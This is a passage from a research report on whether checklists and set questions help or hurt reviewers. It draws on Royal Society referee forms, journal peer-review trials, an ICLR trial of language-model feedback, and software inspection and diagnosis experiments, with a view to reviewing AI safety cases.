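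This alone could shorten the average report. Suppose, with invented numbers, referees always write 600 words about a doubtful paper and 60 about a straightforward one. If the share of straightforward papers rises from 20% to 60%, the average report falls from 492 words to 276, although nobody has changed how they review.

The Society also cut the time allowed for a report from a month to two weeks in the late 1890s, around when it introduced the form. Referees routinely missed the new deadline, so it probably explains little, though time pressure did affect some reviews. In 1907 Andrew Gray told Larmor, by then secretary, that he had read a paper with all the care he could, but that "verification or checking" had been impossible in the time. Asking him for a free letter instead of a completed form would not have given him more time.

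The form does not seem to have made referees much faster, either. In the 1890s, refereeing a *Transactions* paper added seven to twelve weeks to the decision. Usually two referees read the single manuscript in turn, so each took about three and a half to six weeks. In the 1920s, a decision on a *Proceedings* paper took about 70 days on average, usually with one referee. The Society had needed 35 to 40 days for *Proceedings* papers without referees, so refereeing added about four or five weeks. These figures are rough and mostly measure how long manuscripts sat waiting.

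### Eleven page counts

The obvious test is to measure the length of the reports. Fyfe, Squazzoni and colleagues assembled records of 6,665 submitted papers and 1,015 referees between 1865 and 1965. They could count the reports and referees, but they could not count the words in each report because the text was not available in machine-readable form.

The catalogue does give page counts for individual reports. Besides those already mentioned, it lists letters by Clifton from 1874, 1889 and 1891, and a 19-page letter by Stokes from 1852 on Lord Brougham's experiments with light. It also lists reports from the years of the printed form by William Hicks (1910), Robert Robertson (1929) and Sidney Gates (1950). With Clifton's letter of 1877, Stokes's of 1879 and Lamb's first two reports on Ayrton, these make a small sample of eleven.

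| Report | Format | Pages | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stokes, 1852 | Letter | 19 | Unfavourable |
| Clifton, 1874 | Letter | 6 | Critical: main points already in print |
| Clifton, 1877 | Letter | 24 | Against the *Transactions*, for the *Proceedings* |
| Stokes, 1879 | Letter | 2 | Favourable |
| Clifton, 1889 | Letter | 3 | Unfavourable, with a fuller review promised |
| Clifton, 1891 | Report and letter | 13 | Against the *Transactions* |
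| Lamb, 1904 | Form A | 4 | Against the *Transactions*, for the *Proceedings* |
| Hicks, 1910 | Form C | 2 | Favourable |
| Lamb, 1915 | Form D | 2 | Favourable |
| Robertson, 1929 | Form D | 2 | Favourable |
| Gates, 1950 | Form E | 1 | Favourable, with suggestions |

The six earlier reports average about 11 pages and the five on forms average 2.2, but five of the six earlier reports are critical and four of the five later ones are favourable. Stokes's favourable letter of 1879 was no longer than the favourable reports on forms. The earlier critical reports range from 3 to 24 pages, and the only later one has 4. The form could therefore have greatly shortened critical reports, or the difference in verdicts could account for the whole drop in length.

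The records come from a few referees and authors who were not chosen at random, and Clifton, who seems to have been unusually talkative, wrote four of the six earlier reports. Page counts also overstate how much referees wrote on the forms. Lamb's one-line recommendation of 1915, for example, counts as two pages.

Ferlier, whose knowledge of the archive goes well beyond any such sample, writes that the printed sheet formalised the process but that the length of responses still varied significantly. Some referees answered yes or no, and others discussed the topic fully. Some also attached a longer report on a separate sheet, so the space on the form was never a strict limit, but the form made it easier for referees with less to say to stop early. Stopping early resembles satisficing, but a referee with no objections would have done the same.

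### Whether shorter meant shallower

The archive has some thorough reviews from the first years of the form. In May 1901 one referee, George Burch, wanted four pages cut from a paper on colour because they dealt with experiments that had not yet been done. He also wanted some tables removed, others rearranged and a graph replotted. *A History of Scientific Journals* suggests that referees of this period had become more willing to ask for complicated changes than their predecessors, who had mostly suggested deletions. If so, reviews were in one respect getting deeper at about the time the form arrived.

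Short reports could also contain the important criticisms. Two other referees considered Ayrton's posthumous paper in 1926. Geoffrey Ingram Taylor advised against publishing it because the experiments seemed inconclusive. Harold Jeffreys was unsure, as he thought the experiments good and worth publishing but the theory "very thin". The catalogue summarises each report in a sentence or two, and the originals may be longer, but even the summaries contain two specific criticisms and a disagreement about whether the experiments were sound enough to print. The Society published the paper despite the referees' doubts.

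The approvals without reasons are harder to defend. According to the catalogue's summary, Hicks's 1910 report consists of a recommendation to publish another of Ayrton's papers on oscillating water. The Society did not publish the paper, and whatever its reason, Hicks had offered no argument that anyone could have weighed against it.

When needed, the Society could also get a deeper review by asking more people. A paper by the Indian physicist and Nobel laureate C. V. Raman spent over a year in review in the mid-1940s and went to six referees before the physics committee concluded that the paper's opinions were scientifically unsound. The Society's governing council had to decide what to tell him. For papers like this, the form was only the first step, and most of the scrutiny took place in committee and by correspondence.

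The proportion of papers the Society did not publish stayed between 8.5% and 13.5% from 1865 to 1965, so the form did not make referees noticeably harsher or more lenient overall. We can't tell from this whether they missed more errors, because published papers with missed errors are counted together with sound ones. The referees' task was also very different from judging a safety case. Fellows had already vouched for the papers, most were published, and carelessly approving one usually led only to a weak article. A one-line approval might be sensible for such papers but dangerous in a review of whether to release an AI model.

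Historians could do a better study by transcribing a random sample of the Royal Society's reports and comparing those that gave the same verdict on papers of similar length. The Society counts 6,094 reports from 1832 to 1917, and it put those from 1949 to 1954 online in 2024, as it announced in *Alan Turing and DNA papers among historical peer review reports made public*. The years from late 1894 to 1898 would be especially useful, because referees then had Evans's questions but still answered them on their own paper. If reports got shorter in 1894, the questions probably caused it, but if they got shorter only after 1898, the likelier cause is the size of the gaps on the printed sheet.

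## Journal trials of reviewer checklists and set questions

A few modern journals and conferences have compared reviewers who were given a form with reviewers who were not, which the Royal Society never did with its own form. They measured very different outcomes, from the number of words reviewers wrote to the completeness of the published article.

### Nine questions at Elsevier

The closest modern counterpart to the Royal Society's form is a pilot at Elsevier, a large academic publisher. In August 2022 Elsevier added nine questions to the review pages of 220 journals that had used no set questions before. Malički and Mehmani (2024), in *Structured peer review*, analysed 214 reports, the first two on each of 107 manuscripts from 23 of those journals.

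Eight of the nine questions had an open text box, and the last, on language editing, had a yes/no menu. Reviewers could skip any question and still had a free box for comments to the authors. The pilot therefore added questions with prose answers to open-ended review, and it provides no evidence about tick-boxes. It also had no randomised control group.

The table shortens the questions. Its last column covers the 105 reviewers who also pasted an ordinary full report into the free box.

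| Question | Reviewers who agreed | Full reports that raised the topic |
|---|---|---|
| Are the objectives and rationale clear? | 58% | 16–65% |
| Is there enough detail to replicate the study? | 60% | 73% |
| Are the statistics appropriate and well described? | 52% | 71% |
| Should the tables or figures change? | 64% | 16–65% |
| Do the data support the conclusions? | 53% | 65% |
| Do the authors emphasise the study's strengths? | 64% | 1% |
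| Do the authors state its limitations? | 67% | 16% |
| Does the structure or writing need improving? | 72% | 16–65% |
| Does it need language editing? | 58% | 16–65% |

Reviewers accepted the questions readily, and 92% answered all nine. The others left 24 answers blank in total, ten of them on whether the data support the conclusions. That question is the closest equivalent to asking whether a safety case's evidence supports its top claim.

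The answers were short. Those to the question about replication were the longest, with a median of 27 words. Malički and Mehmani report a median total of 161 words for the eight text boxes, but a range of 73 to 157 for the middle half of the totals, so one of these figures must be a misprint. Either way, a typical reviewer wrote about 20 words or fewer per question.

It is harder to tell whether reviews got shorter overall. The full reports in the free box had a median of 482 words and a mean of 580, compared with a mean of 368 for 6.8 million reviews in the Web of Science database. Those full reports alone come to about 285 words per reviewer across all 214, and the answers to the questions probably bring the total to 400 or more. Some of that is repetition, since many reviewers seem to have written their usual report and then answered the questions. Another 69 reviewers left the free box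 empty. If they would otherwise have written a few hundred words, the questions made their reviews much shorter, but the pilot can't show whether they would have.

The full reports touched on a median of four of the nine topics, and Malički and Mehmani infer that directing reviewers might produce more thorough reports. The table suggests a smaller gain than that median implies, because most reviewers writing freely already discussed the methods, the statistics and the conclusions. They almost never commented on whether the authors had emphasised their strengths, and few asked for more limitations. Still, each of the three commonly discussed topics was missing from more than a quarter of the full reports, and the set questions did get answers on them, though sometimes only "yes".

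The figures overstate agreement, because two reviewers who both answered yes counted as agreeing even if they suggested different changes. The 58% agreement on the language question could arise by chance. If every reviewer said yes 70% of the time regardless of the manuscript, two of them would agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Agreement was lowest on the statistics and the conclusions, where an editor most needs to know who is right.

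Reviewers agreed on the final recommendation for 41% of the 107 manuscripts, compared with 31% at the same journals from 2019 to 2021, a difference of about 11 manuscripts. The earlier figure was not limited to the first two reports, and larger groups of reviewers agree less often, so some of the rise may come from this difference in counting.

PeerJ, which published the study, also posted the reviews of it. One reviewer made the substantial point that Malički and Mehmani had not compared reviewers' recommendations before and after, so nobody can tell whether the questions made reviewers harsher or more lenient. The same reviewer entered "no comment" three times, apparently in the remaining boxes of PeerJ's own form.

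Malički and Mehmani then proposed a more closed form, in which reviewers would choose between "Not applicable", "Beyond my expertise", "Yes" and "No", and only "No" would come with a text box. This makes agreement easier to calculate, but it also makes "Yes" the answer that takes the least effort. The "Beyond my expertise" option would be worth copying for safety cases, since few reviewers can judge every part of one.

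Imperiale (2024), in *Structured reviews pilot in mSphere*, announced a six-month trial at another journal, where reviewers would answer specific questions on matters such as controls, figures and citations but would still have to write their usual narrative. He expected the questions to help reviewers check that the narrative had left out nothing critical. The announcement came before the pilot began, so it has no results.

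### Giving reviewers a reporting guideline

Medical journals have run randomised trials, mostly of reporting guidelines, which list what a paper must state, such as how the researchers allocated patients to treatments. The best known is CONSORT, which covers reports of randomised trials. Most of its items are close to closed questions, because the paper either gives the information or doesn't.

*Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (Cobo, Selva-O'Callagham and colleagues, 2007) reports the first of these trials, which ran in 2004 and 2005 at *Medicina Clínica*, a weekly medical journal in Barcelona. The researchers randomly divided 129 papers into four groups, and every paper went to two clinical reviewers. In one group there was no further intervention. In the second, the papers also went to a statistician. In the third, the clinical reviewers received a letter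 enclosing a guideline, and the fourth group had both the statistician and the letter. Two assessors who did not know the groups scored 115 of the papers before and after review on 36 items, for a total between 36 and 180.

Adding a statistician increased the improvement by 5.5 points. Sending the guideline increased it by 0.9, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 2.1. The interval includes zero, but it suggests that any harm to the papers was small. The letter was a weak intervention, however. It offered the guideline as a convenience, and nobody asked the reviewers whether they had used it. Reviewers who never opened the guideline could not have been helped or distracted by it.

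The journal's next trial, *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (Cobo, Cortés and colleagues, 2011), randomised 92 papers that had already passed ordinary review. For 51 of them, the authors also received a review from a senior statistician who had used the relevant guideline to look for missing items. These extra reviews averaged 446 words and 13.5 suggestions, and each took about 28 minutes of reading and 41 of writing.

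Most suggestions stayed close to the guideline's wording, such as "Please provide baseline characteristics of study participants". Some went further. In one, the reviewer asked the authors to check whether their results changed with different cut-off points for grouping a numerical variable. So an expert working from a list can write as much as an ordinary referee does and can use an item as the starting point for a real criticism. But 446 words over 13.5 suggestions comes to about 33 words each, not much more than the longest answers in the Elsevier pilot.

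The extra review seems to have helped somewhat. Overall quality on a five-point scale rose by 0.25 points more than in the control group (interval −0.05 to 0.54), and 43% of the papers improved, compared with 20% of the controls. Four control papers received the extra review by mistake. When papers are grouped by the reviews they actually received, the difference is 0.33 and the interval excludes zero. The authors followed the ordinary reviewers' suggestions more closely than the statistician's. Cobo and colleagues suspect that many authors were unaware of the guidelines when they designed their studies, and that by the time of review it was too late. A developer who receives a list-based review of a finished safety case may be in the same position if the missing item is a test that nobody ran.

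*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools these two trials and finds no clear effect of "using a checklist" on the final manuscript (0.19 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.61). That average isn't very informative, because it combines the effect of a letter that reviewers could ignore with the effect of an additional expert's review.

### A reminder by email

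Speich, Mann and colleagues (2023) tested reminders on a larger scale in *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness*. Editorial offices sent reviewers an extra email listing the ten most important and poorly reported guideline items, with a short description of each. They told reviewers to check the manuscript for these items and ask the authors for any that were missing. The control group got only the usual instructions.

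One trial covered reports of randomised trials at seven journals, including the BMJ, and the other covered trial protocols at BMJ Open. The outcome was the share of the ten items that the published article reported adequately.

| | Published papers | With the email | Without it | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial reports | 243 | 69.3% | 66.6% | 2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
| Trial protocols | 178 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |

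The email also made no clear difference to how long the first decision took or how many manuscripts the journals rejected. Speich and colleagues suggest that unpaid reviewers with heavy workloads may not want another task, and that experts in a medical field may know the guidelines no better than manuscript authors do. They add that reviewers may have asked for missing items that the authors then did not add. They had not yet analysed what the reviewers wrote, so the trials cannot show at which stage the email failed to have an effect.

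As an alternative, they recommend hiring people to check papers against the guidelines, and they describe the results as strong. One of their two sources is the 2011 trial at *Medicina Clínica*, whose investigators called the effect smaller than they had hypothesised. The other is *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting* (Blanco, Schroter and colleagues, 2020), a trial at BMJ Open with 24 manuscripts, of which only 18 reached the revision stage. Dedicated checkers probably work better than reminders, but the evidence is weaker than their description suggests.

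### Beginners with a yes/no tool

The largest gains in detection come from people who had never reviewed a trial report. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) recruited 119 of them, mostly physicians, and gave each person one manuscript and an online tool called COBPeer. The tool breaks eight CONSORT topics into bullet points, and after a short training module, users marked each as reported or not. They also did a ninth check, on whether the paper's main outcome differed from the one the researchers had registered in advance.

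Chauvin and colleagues compared the beginners with the journals' own reviewers of the same manuscripts, who averaged 2.5 per paper. Experienced systematic reviewers, who combine the results of many trials, judged which topics each manuscript really reported inadequately. The study compared two ways of detecting a problem, as one might compare two medical tests, and did not randomly assign anyone to either.

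| | Beginners with COBPeer | Journals' reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete CONSORT topics flagged | 86% | 20% |
| Complete CONSORT topics correctly left alone | 61% | 77% |
| Changed main outcomes flagged | 61% | 11% |
| Unchanged main outcomes correctly left alone | 77% | 98% |

The beginners found far more problems than the journals' reviewers but also raised many more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes to check a false alarm. Over all nine checks, 352 of the beginners' 593 flags were right (59%), compared with 80 of the 211 raised by the journals' reviewers (38%). Since 39% of all the topics were inadequate, the journals' reviewers would have been right about as often if they had flagged topics at random. Their comments may have been reasonable on other grounds, because the systematic reviewers counted a topic as inadequate only if it would hinder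 a later analysis.

Chauvin and colleagues' main outcome was how many of the nine topics each side classified correctly. The beginners averaged 6.39 and the journals' reviewers 5.03. Someone who flagged nothing in any manuscript would have scored 5.46, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of review when most items are fine.

The tool worked best on simple facts such as trial registration, where the beginners flagged 89% of the incomplete manuscripts and wrongly flagged only 5% of the others. But they wrongly flagged 44 of the 48 manuscripts that reported harms to patients adequately. COBPeer counted a topic as incomplete if even one bullet point was missing, so its users could not say that an omission was too small to matter. A safety case form that required a tick for every item would have the same weakness.

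The comparison also favors the tool in other ways. Its users had one task and knew they were in a study, while the journals' reviewers had to judge the whole paper without any prompt about reporting. The beginners also checked only the nine topics, so their results do not show what an expert would miss while filling in the same form.

### How both results can be right

These findings are compatible because the studies measured different stages of the process. For a missing item to be added before publication, the reviewer has to read the list and notice the gap, the editor has to pass the comment on, and the authors have to fix it. Chauvin and colleagues measured only whether the reviewer flagged the gap. Speich and colleagues assessed the published article, so a failure at any of these steps could affect their result.

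Suppose that 40% of the required items are missing at submission and that reviewers without a list notice a fifth of them, which is close to what Chauvin and colleagues found. Suppose also that reviewers who use a list notice four-fifths, a little below the COBPeer result. Finally, suppose that only a third of reviewers who receive the email act on it and that authors fix half of what reviewers point out. These last two figures are invented. Without the email, reviewers notice 20% of the gaps and authors fix 10%, so published papers include 4 percentage points more of the required items than the submissions did. With the email, reviewers notice 40%, authors fix 20%, and the gain is 8 points.

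The email has doubled detection, but the published papers differ by only 4 points. Both of Speich and colleagues' confidence intervals include a difference of that size. Their trials are good evidence that an email reminder does little for readers of the published papers, but weak evidence that checklists don't help reviewers notice problems.

The early steps should be easier to achieve for safety cases, since a contracted reviewer who has to return a completed checklist will at least have read it. The later steps may be harder, because a developer can decide for itself whether to act on a comment, while a journal author usually has to satisfy an editor.

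### Automated feedback at ICLR

A much larger trial, at ICLR 2025, tested prompts that depended on what the reviewer had already written. Every reviewer filled in the same headings (summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions). Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, randomly selected about half of the 44,831 submitted reviews for private feedback from a system of five language models, and 18,946 received it.

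The feedback dealt with vague criticisms, questions that the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. The system was designed not to suggest new criticisms. Reviewers could ignore the feedback, and neither the authors nor the people deciding on acceptance saw it. The trial therefore tests whether prompts make reviewers explain the flaws they have found, and it cannot show whether prompts help them find more.

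Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% of the control group. Those who revised added 80 words on average, but they were probably the more conscientious reviewers to begin with. The fair comparison is between everyone selected for feedback, whether or not they used it, and the control group, and that difference was 14 words. Authors wrote longer replies to the selected reviews (855 words compared with 807), and the acceptance rate did not change significantly.

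Thakkar and colleagues had two blinded researchers compare 100 original reviews with their revised versions, and the researchers preferred the revision 89% of the time. The sample came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result shows how the feedback can improve reviews when reviewers use it.

Two of their examples show why added length is an unreliable sign of depth. One reviewer had objected that some theorems rested on a strong assumption. When the system asked why that was a problem, the reviewer cited earlier work that did without the assumption and asked what prevented the authors from doing the same. Another reviewer had complained that a paper covered too few visual tasks. The system suggested two sample questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted them in word for word. Both reviews got longer, but only the first contains more of the reviewer's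 own thinking.

Reviewers who received fewer comments adopted a larger share of them. This is only weak support for short lists, because the number of comments was not randomised and careless reviewers may have received more.

A follow-up prompt of this kind might suit safety case reviews better than a longer form. The expert would first criticise the case freely, and someone would then ask which step each criticism undermines and whether it changes the conclusion.

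### Checklists learned from old reviews

In the newest study of checklists, *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026), Liu, Guo and colleagues start from how little reviewers overlap in the issues they raise. They reanalysed the papers that NeurIPS sent to two committees in 2021 and estimated that a single reviewer raises about 6% of the separate issues that a very large pool would eventually raise. In 81% of cases, only one reviewer raised a given issue. These results support using a shared checklist, but they support adding reviewers equally well.

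Liu and colleagues used a language model to group thousands of past criticisms into checklists of different lengths, keeping only points that a reader could verify in the paper itself. They then used language models as reviewers, each limited to a narrow range of concerns unless it had a checklist. They compared the scores of small panels with the average score of a large panel that had no checklist.

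The mean squared error of a panel's score is V/N + b², where V is the variance of individual scores, N is the number of reviewers, and b is any systematic shift the checklist causes in their scores. Adding reviewers reduces only V/N.

On the NeurIPS papers, a checklist of 100 items reduced the error of one reviewer from 0.82 to 0.21 and that of a panel of four from 0.21 to 0.10. These figures imply that the checklist cut V from 0.82 to about 0.15 and added a b² of about 0.06. Panels with and without the checklist are equally accurate when 0.82/N = 0.15/N + 0.06, which gives about 11 reviewers, close to the ten that Liu and colleagues report. On papers from ICLR 2022, the two were equally accurate at five reviewers. So a checklist makes small panels more accurate and large ones less accurate, as in the invented example with 20 flaws, though the crossover there came at two reviewers.

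The measure has a serious limitation for safety cases. Its target is the average score that unaided reviewers would give. If a checklist led every reviewer to notice a fatal flaw that unaided reviewers usually miss, their scores would drop and the formula would count the drop as bias.

The length of the list mattered too. Liu and colleagues gave a language model the paper and a checklist to see how many of 32 points raised by human reviewers it could find. It found 94% with the 100-item list and 34% with a list of 2,000 much narrower items. The broad questions left the model room to find specific problems, while the narrow ones mostly asked about details of other papers. People may respond differently, but this fits the suggestion from memory research that a few broad questions do less harm than many narrow ones.

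Liu and colleagues also ran a small test in which twenty participants ranked sets of three papers, sometimes with a checklist that a language model had already filled in. They put 22% of pairs in the wrong order with the checklist and 48% without it; guessing would give 50%. The completed checklist helped people rank papers, but the participants wrote no reviews, and the test did not examine what happens when experts have to complete a checklist themselves.

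### Length, coverage, agreement and detection

The table compares the studies on the outcomes that matter here. "Listed points" are the topics or items on the list the reviewers received.

| Study | What reviewers received | Length of review | Listed points | Agreement | Final paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malički and Mehmani | Nine questions, eight in prose | About 20 words per answer; half also wrote a full report | 92% answered all; free reports covered four | 41% on the recommendation, up from 31% | Not measured |
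| Cobo and colleagues, 2007 | An optional guideline | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | No clear gain |
| Cobo and colleagues, 2011 | Nothing; a statistician added a guideline review | 446 words for the added review | 13.5 suggestions per paper | Not measured | Probably a small gain |
| Speich and colleagues | An emailed reminder of ten items | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | No clear gain |
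| Chauvin and colleagues | A yes/no tool, for beginners | Not measured | 86% of incomplete topics flagged, against 20% | Not measured | Not measured |
| Thakkar and colleagues | Feedback on their own draft | 14 words longer | No list | Not measured | Acceptance rate unchanged |
| Liu and colleagues | A checklist, for simulated reviewers | Not measured | Not measured | Scores much closer together | Not measured |

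None of these studies randomly assigned experts to either answer a list of questions or write freely, then compared the length of their reviews. The Elsevier pilot comes closest, but its short answers could mean either that reviewers stopped early or that they had put their criticisms in the free-text box.

No one counted the flaws reviewers found outside the list either, though this outcome best separates a list's helpful effects from its harmful ones. Speich and colleagues may already have some of the data. They collected reviewers' comments from a subsample of their manuscripts to see whether the email led to more requests for the ten items. Counting the other criticisms in those reports would show whether reviewers who got the email wrote less about everything else.

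## Experiments with known flaws in software, accounts and diagnosis

Since the 1990s, software engineers have run the kind of experiment missing from the journal trials. They give people a document with known faults, tell them how to read it and count the faults they find. Auditing researchers have done much the same with cases of company fraud, and medical researchers with patients whose diagnosis the researchers already know.

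The results conflict, and most of the differences seem to depend on whether the reader has to do some work or only tick a box, whether the flaw is on the checklist, and whether the reader has already formed a view.

### Carrying out a task instead of ticking a box

Before writing a program, many software teams inspect its requirements document, which sets out what the program has to do. Several people read the document separately and note its faults, then usually meet to combine their findings. *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection* (2026) distinguishes several ways of reading. In ad hoc reading, the software version of open-ended review, inspectors are guided by their own interests and experience. In checklist-based reading, they work through a list of things to check.

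Scenario-based reading replaces the list with a procedure, called a scenario, for the inspector to carry out on the document. Each member of a team gets a different one. Porter and Votta (1998), in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, describe three scenarios built from an ordinary checklist. An inspector can answer a typical checklist question, such as whether the document defines all interfaces clearly, after skimming the relevant pages. In the scenario for inconsistent data, the inspector instead goes through the data objects and checks the specification of each. In some steps the inspector has to identify something, such as a function or the precision the system needs, which requires searching the document.

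One closed question in the biological weapons example was whether the protocol questions cover every laboratory step on the experts' list. A scenario for the same issue might run:

1. Copy out the laboratory steps from the experts' list.
2. Next to each step, write the test question that covers it.
3. For each pair, describe one way a user could get help with the step that the question would not detect.

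A reviewer can't complete step 3 with a tick, and anyone who attempts it is likely to run into the defeater about follow-up questions.

Porter, Votta and Victor Basili first compared the three methods with 48 graduate students and published the results in 1995. Porter and Votta then repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company. Teams of three inspected two specifications, one for a system that monitors water levels (24 pages, 42 known faults) and one for a car's cruise control (31 pages, 26 known faults). The faults were either in the original documents or introduced by accident when the researchers adapted them. Each inspector had two hours alone with a document before the team met.

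The table gives the average share of known faults that a team reported, calculated from the results of the individual inspections.

| Readers | Ad hoc | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students (32 team inspections) | 37% | 33% | 51% |
| Professionals (12 team inspections) | 25% | 16% | 38% |

Scenarios did best in both groups. The checklist did no better than ad hoc reading among the students and worse among the professionals. The professionals' best checklist inspection found about the same share of faults (19%) as their worst ad hoc inspection. Porter and Votta report that the difference among the professionals is statistically significant, although they write in their summary only that the checklist was "no more effective". Each figure for the professionals comes from only four inspections, but the result is still unusually direct evidence that a checklist can make a review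 by professionals shallower.

The ad hoc readers also had some guidance, because everyone received a classification of faults with eight broad categories, such as missing functions and ambiguous information. The checklist added detailed questions under those headings. So the experiment compared broad headings with a longer list of narrow questions, and readers who had only the headings did at least as well.

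The team meetings produced no net gain in faults found. The professional teams found 5.0% of the faults for the first time at a meeting, but failed to record 6.7% that a member had already found alone. Porter and Votta suspect that colleagues talk reviewers out of real faults, or that reviewers forget how they arrived at them. The documents' authors did not attend, so the experiment doesn't test the open discussion with authors that some safety practitioners recommend. The result is still a good reason to collect each reviewer's written findings before a panel meets.

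### Why the scenario result may not hold

Other researchers got weaker results with scenarios. *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) lists the attempts to repeat the 1995 experiment with the same two specifications.

| Where | Readers | Did scenarios beat the alternatives? |
|---|---|---|
| Bari | 30 students | No |
| Strathclyde | 50 students | Only on the cruise control document |
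| Linköping | 24 students | No |
| Lucent | 18 professionals | Yes |

The one clearly successful replication came from two of the original researchers. By contrast, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997), in *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, used the original team's materials and found no evidence that scenarios helped, though they did confirm that meetings add nothing. They mention differences in culture and skills among the difficulties of moving the experiment to a new setting.

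Regnell and colleagues also summarise a 1999 meta-analysis by Hayes, who found that the size of the effect varied too much for the experiments to be measuring one common effect. Two proposed explanations are that the American readers knew the notation better and that cruise control was more common in American cars. The second fits poorly with the Strathclyde result, where the scenarios helped European readers with the cruise control document but not with the other one.

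A scenario also combines two changes, narrowing what the reader looks for and telling them how to look. Lanubile and Calefato (2004), in *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, separated these by giving 43 graduate students either scenarios or checklists with an equally narrow focus. They found no evidence that the step-by-step guidance made inspectors more effective or efficient, and the inspectors preferred the focused checklists. If that is right, much of the benefit of scenarios may come from dividing the work among the team, and a short checklist for each reviewer would do nearly as well.

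More instruction can even be counterproductive. In one variant of the scenario method, each inspector takes the role of someone who will rely on the document, such as a tester, who works out test cases from it. In a Trondheim experiment with 48 students, those given fuller instructions for this method took longer and reported fewer potential faults than those given the standard instructions, and their detection rate was no higher.

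Experienced readers seem to gain least. In a 1998 Maryland experiment with 66 students, reading from a set perspective helped those with low or medium experience, but highly experienced readers showed no significant gain over ad hoc reading. NASA professionals improved on general documents, but individually they did not improve on NASA's own kind of document. People may already have a good procedure for reading the types of document they know, which would also explain why the checklist did so badly at Lucent.

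Giving reviewers different roles also does not guarantee that they will find different faults. Regnell and colleagues assigned 30 students to read as a user, a designer or a tester, and the three groups found largely the same faults. A safety case panel that gives its members separate roles should check whether their reports differ, because the earlier calculation for an invented panel showed how much of a panel's value depends on those differences.

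Ciolkowski (2009), in *What do we know about perspective-based reading?*, pooled the experiments on reading from set perspectives. On requirements documents, teams using this method did better than teams reading ad hoc but worse than teams using checklists. This suggests checklists beat ad hoc reading, the opposite of the Lucent result. Ciolkowski also found strong signs of researcher bias, so favourable results from a method's inventors should count for less.

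Usage-based reading looks like the version of task-based reading most relevant to safety cases. The inspector works through the things users will do with the system, starting with the most important. *A replicated experiment of usage-based and checklist-based reading* (Thelin, Andersson and colleagues, 2004) repeated an experiment in which usage-based readers had found more of the most critical faults than checklist readers. Most of the other experiments count every fault equally.

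### Flaws on the list and flaws off it

In the original 1995 experiment, according to Regnell and colleagues, scenario readers found more of the faults their scenarios targeted, and all three methods did about equally well on the rest. Concentrating on some flaws therefore did not seem to distract readers from others, as the fault-tree experiments suggest it can. Porter and Votta estimated that the scenarios addressed only about half of the faults the checklist covered, so there were many other faults on which a loss could have appeared. However, the readers were students with two hours for each document, and the lack of significant differences does not show that the methods performed equally.

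People may miss a flaw even when it is on the checklist. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 software developers to review 160 lines of Java code that registered users on a website. The researchers had planted two security flaws in the code. If a database operation failed, the program wrote the user's password and email address to a log file. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break.

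Braz and colleagues randomly assigned the developers to four groups. One received no special instructions, and the other three were told to look for security problems. Two of those three also had a checklist, either a general one with 22 items or a tailored one with seven. Developers with a checklist had to answer each item with yes, no or irrelevant, and the website warned them if they left any unanswered. Both checklists pointed to both flaws.

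| Group | Developers | Found the logged password | Found the weak scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Asked to look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Asked, with the 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Asked, with the tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

A single sentence about security produced nearly all of the gain. Counting both flaws together, the share found rose from 12% to 54%, a factor of about 4.5. Braz and colleagues describe the sentence as making detection eight times more likely, but that figure is an odds ratio. The checklists produced no clear further gain, even when every item was relevant. With groups of this size, the experiment could easily have missed a gain or loss of 10 to 15 percentage points.

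The instruction to look for security problems worked like one broad question. Some of the developers who didn't receive it said they were thinking about the structure and readability of the code, and three said finding the weak scrambling was not their responsibility. Telling each expert on a safety case panel which topics they are responsible for would take very little effort.

The developers' comments also explain why the checklists added so little. One had overlooked the log file until they read a checklist item about it, so reminders did work for some people. But six of those who had a checklist and still missed the weak scrambling attributed this to lack of knowledge. One had not known that MD5 was so vulnerable and had judged it a good choice. Someone who doesn't know that a method is weak can answer an item about weak methods sincerely and be wrong. COBPeer's beginners did much better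 with a yes/no tool, probably because their items mostly concerned facts that anyone could look up in the manuscript.

Other comparisons of code reading mostly gave similar results. *Testing the Value of Checklists in Code Inspections* (Hatton, 2008) found no evidence that checklists significantly improved inspections by professional engineers. Individuals found about 53% of the faults on average and pairs about 76%, close to the 78% (1 − 0.47²) expected from two independent readers who each find 53%. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (Akinola and Osofisan, 2009) found no difference in faults detected, effort or false alarms. Braz and colleagues cite an exception, an experiment by Oladele and Adedayo in which undergraduates with a checklist found more faults and raised half as many false alarms.

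In *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (2021), Juliane Kämmer and colleagues had advanced medical students diagnose simulated patients. They gave some students a list of possible diagnoses for the patient's main complaint, and varied whether it included the correct one. Students without a list were right 49% of the time. Those with a list were right 75% of the time if it contained the correct diagnosis and 43% if it did not. Chance could easily explain the six-point loss, but not the 26-point gain.

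Taken at face value, these numbers imply that a list containing the right answer with probability p gives an accuracy of 0.75p + 0.43(1 − p). This exceeds 0.49 once p is above about 19%, so even a poor list would be worth having. But the students only had to recognise the right diagnosis, whereas a reviewer who sees "test design" on a list still has to work out what is wrong with the test.

### Warning signs in company accounts

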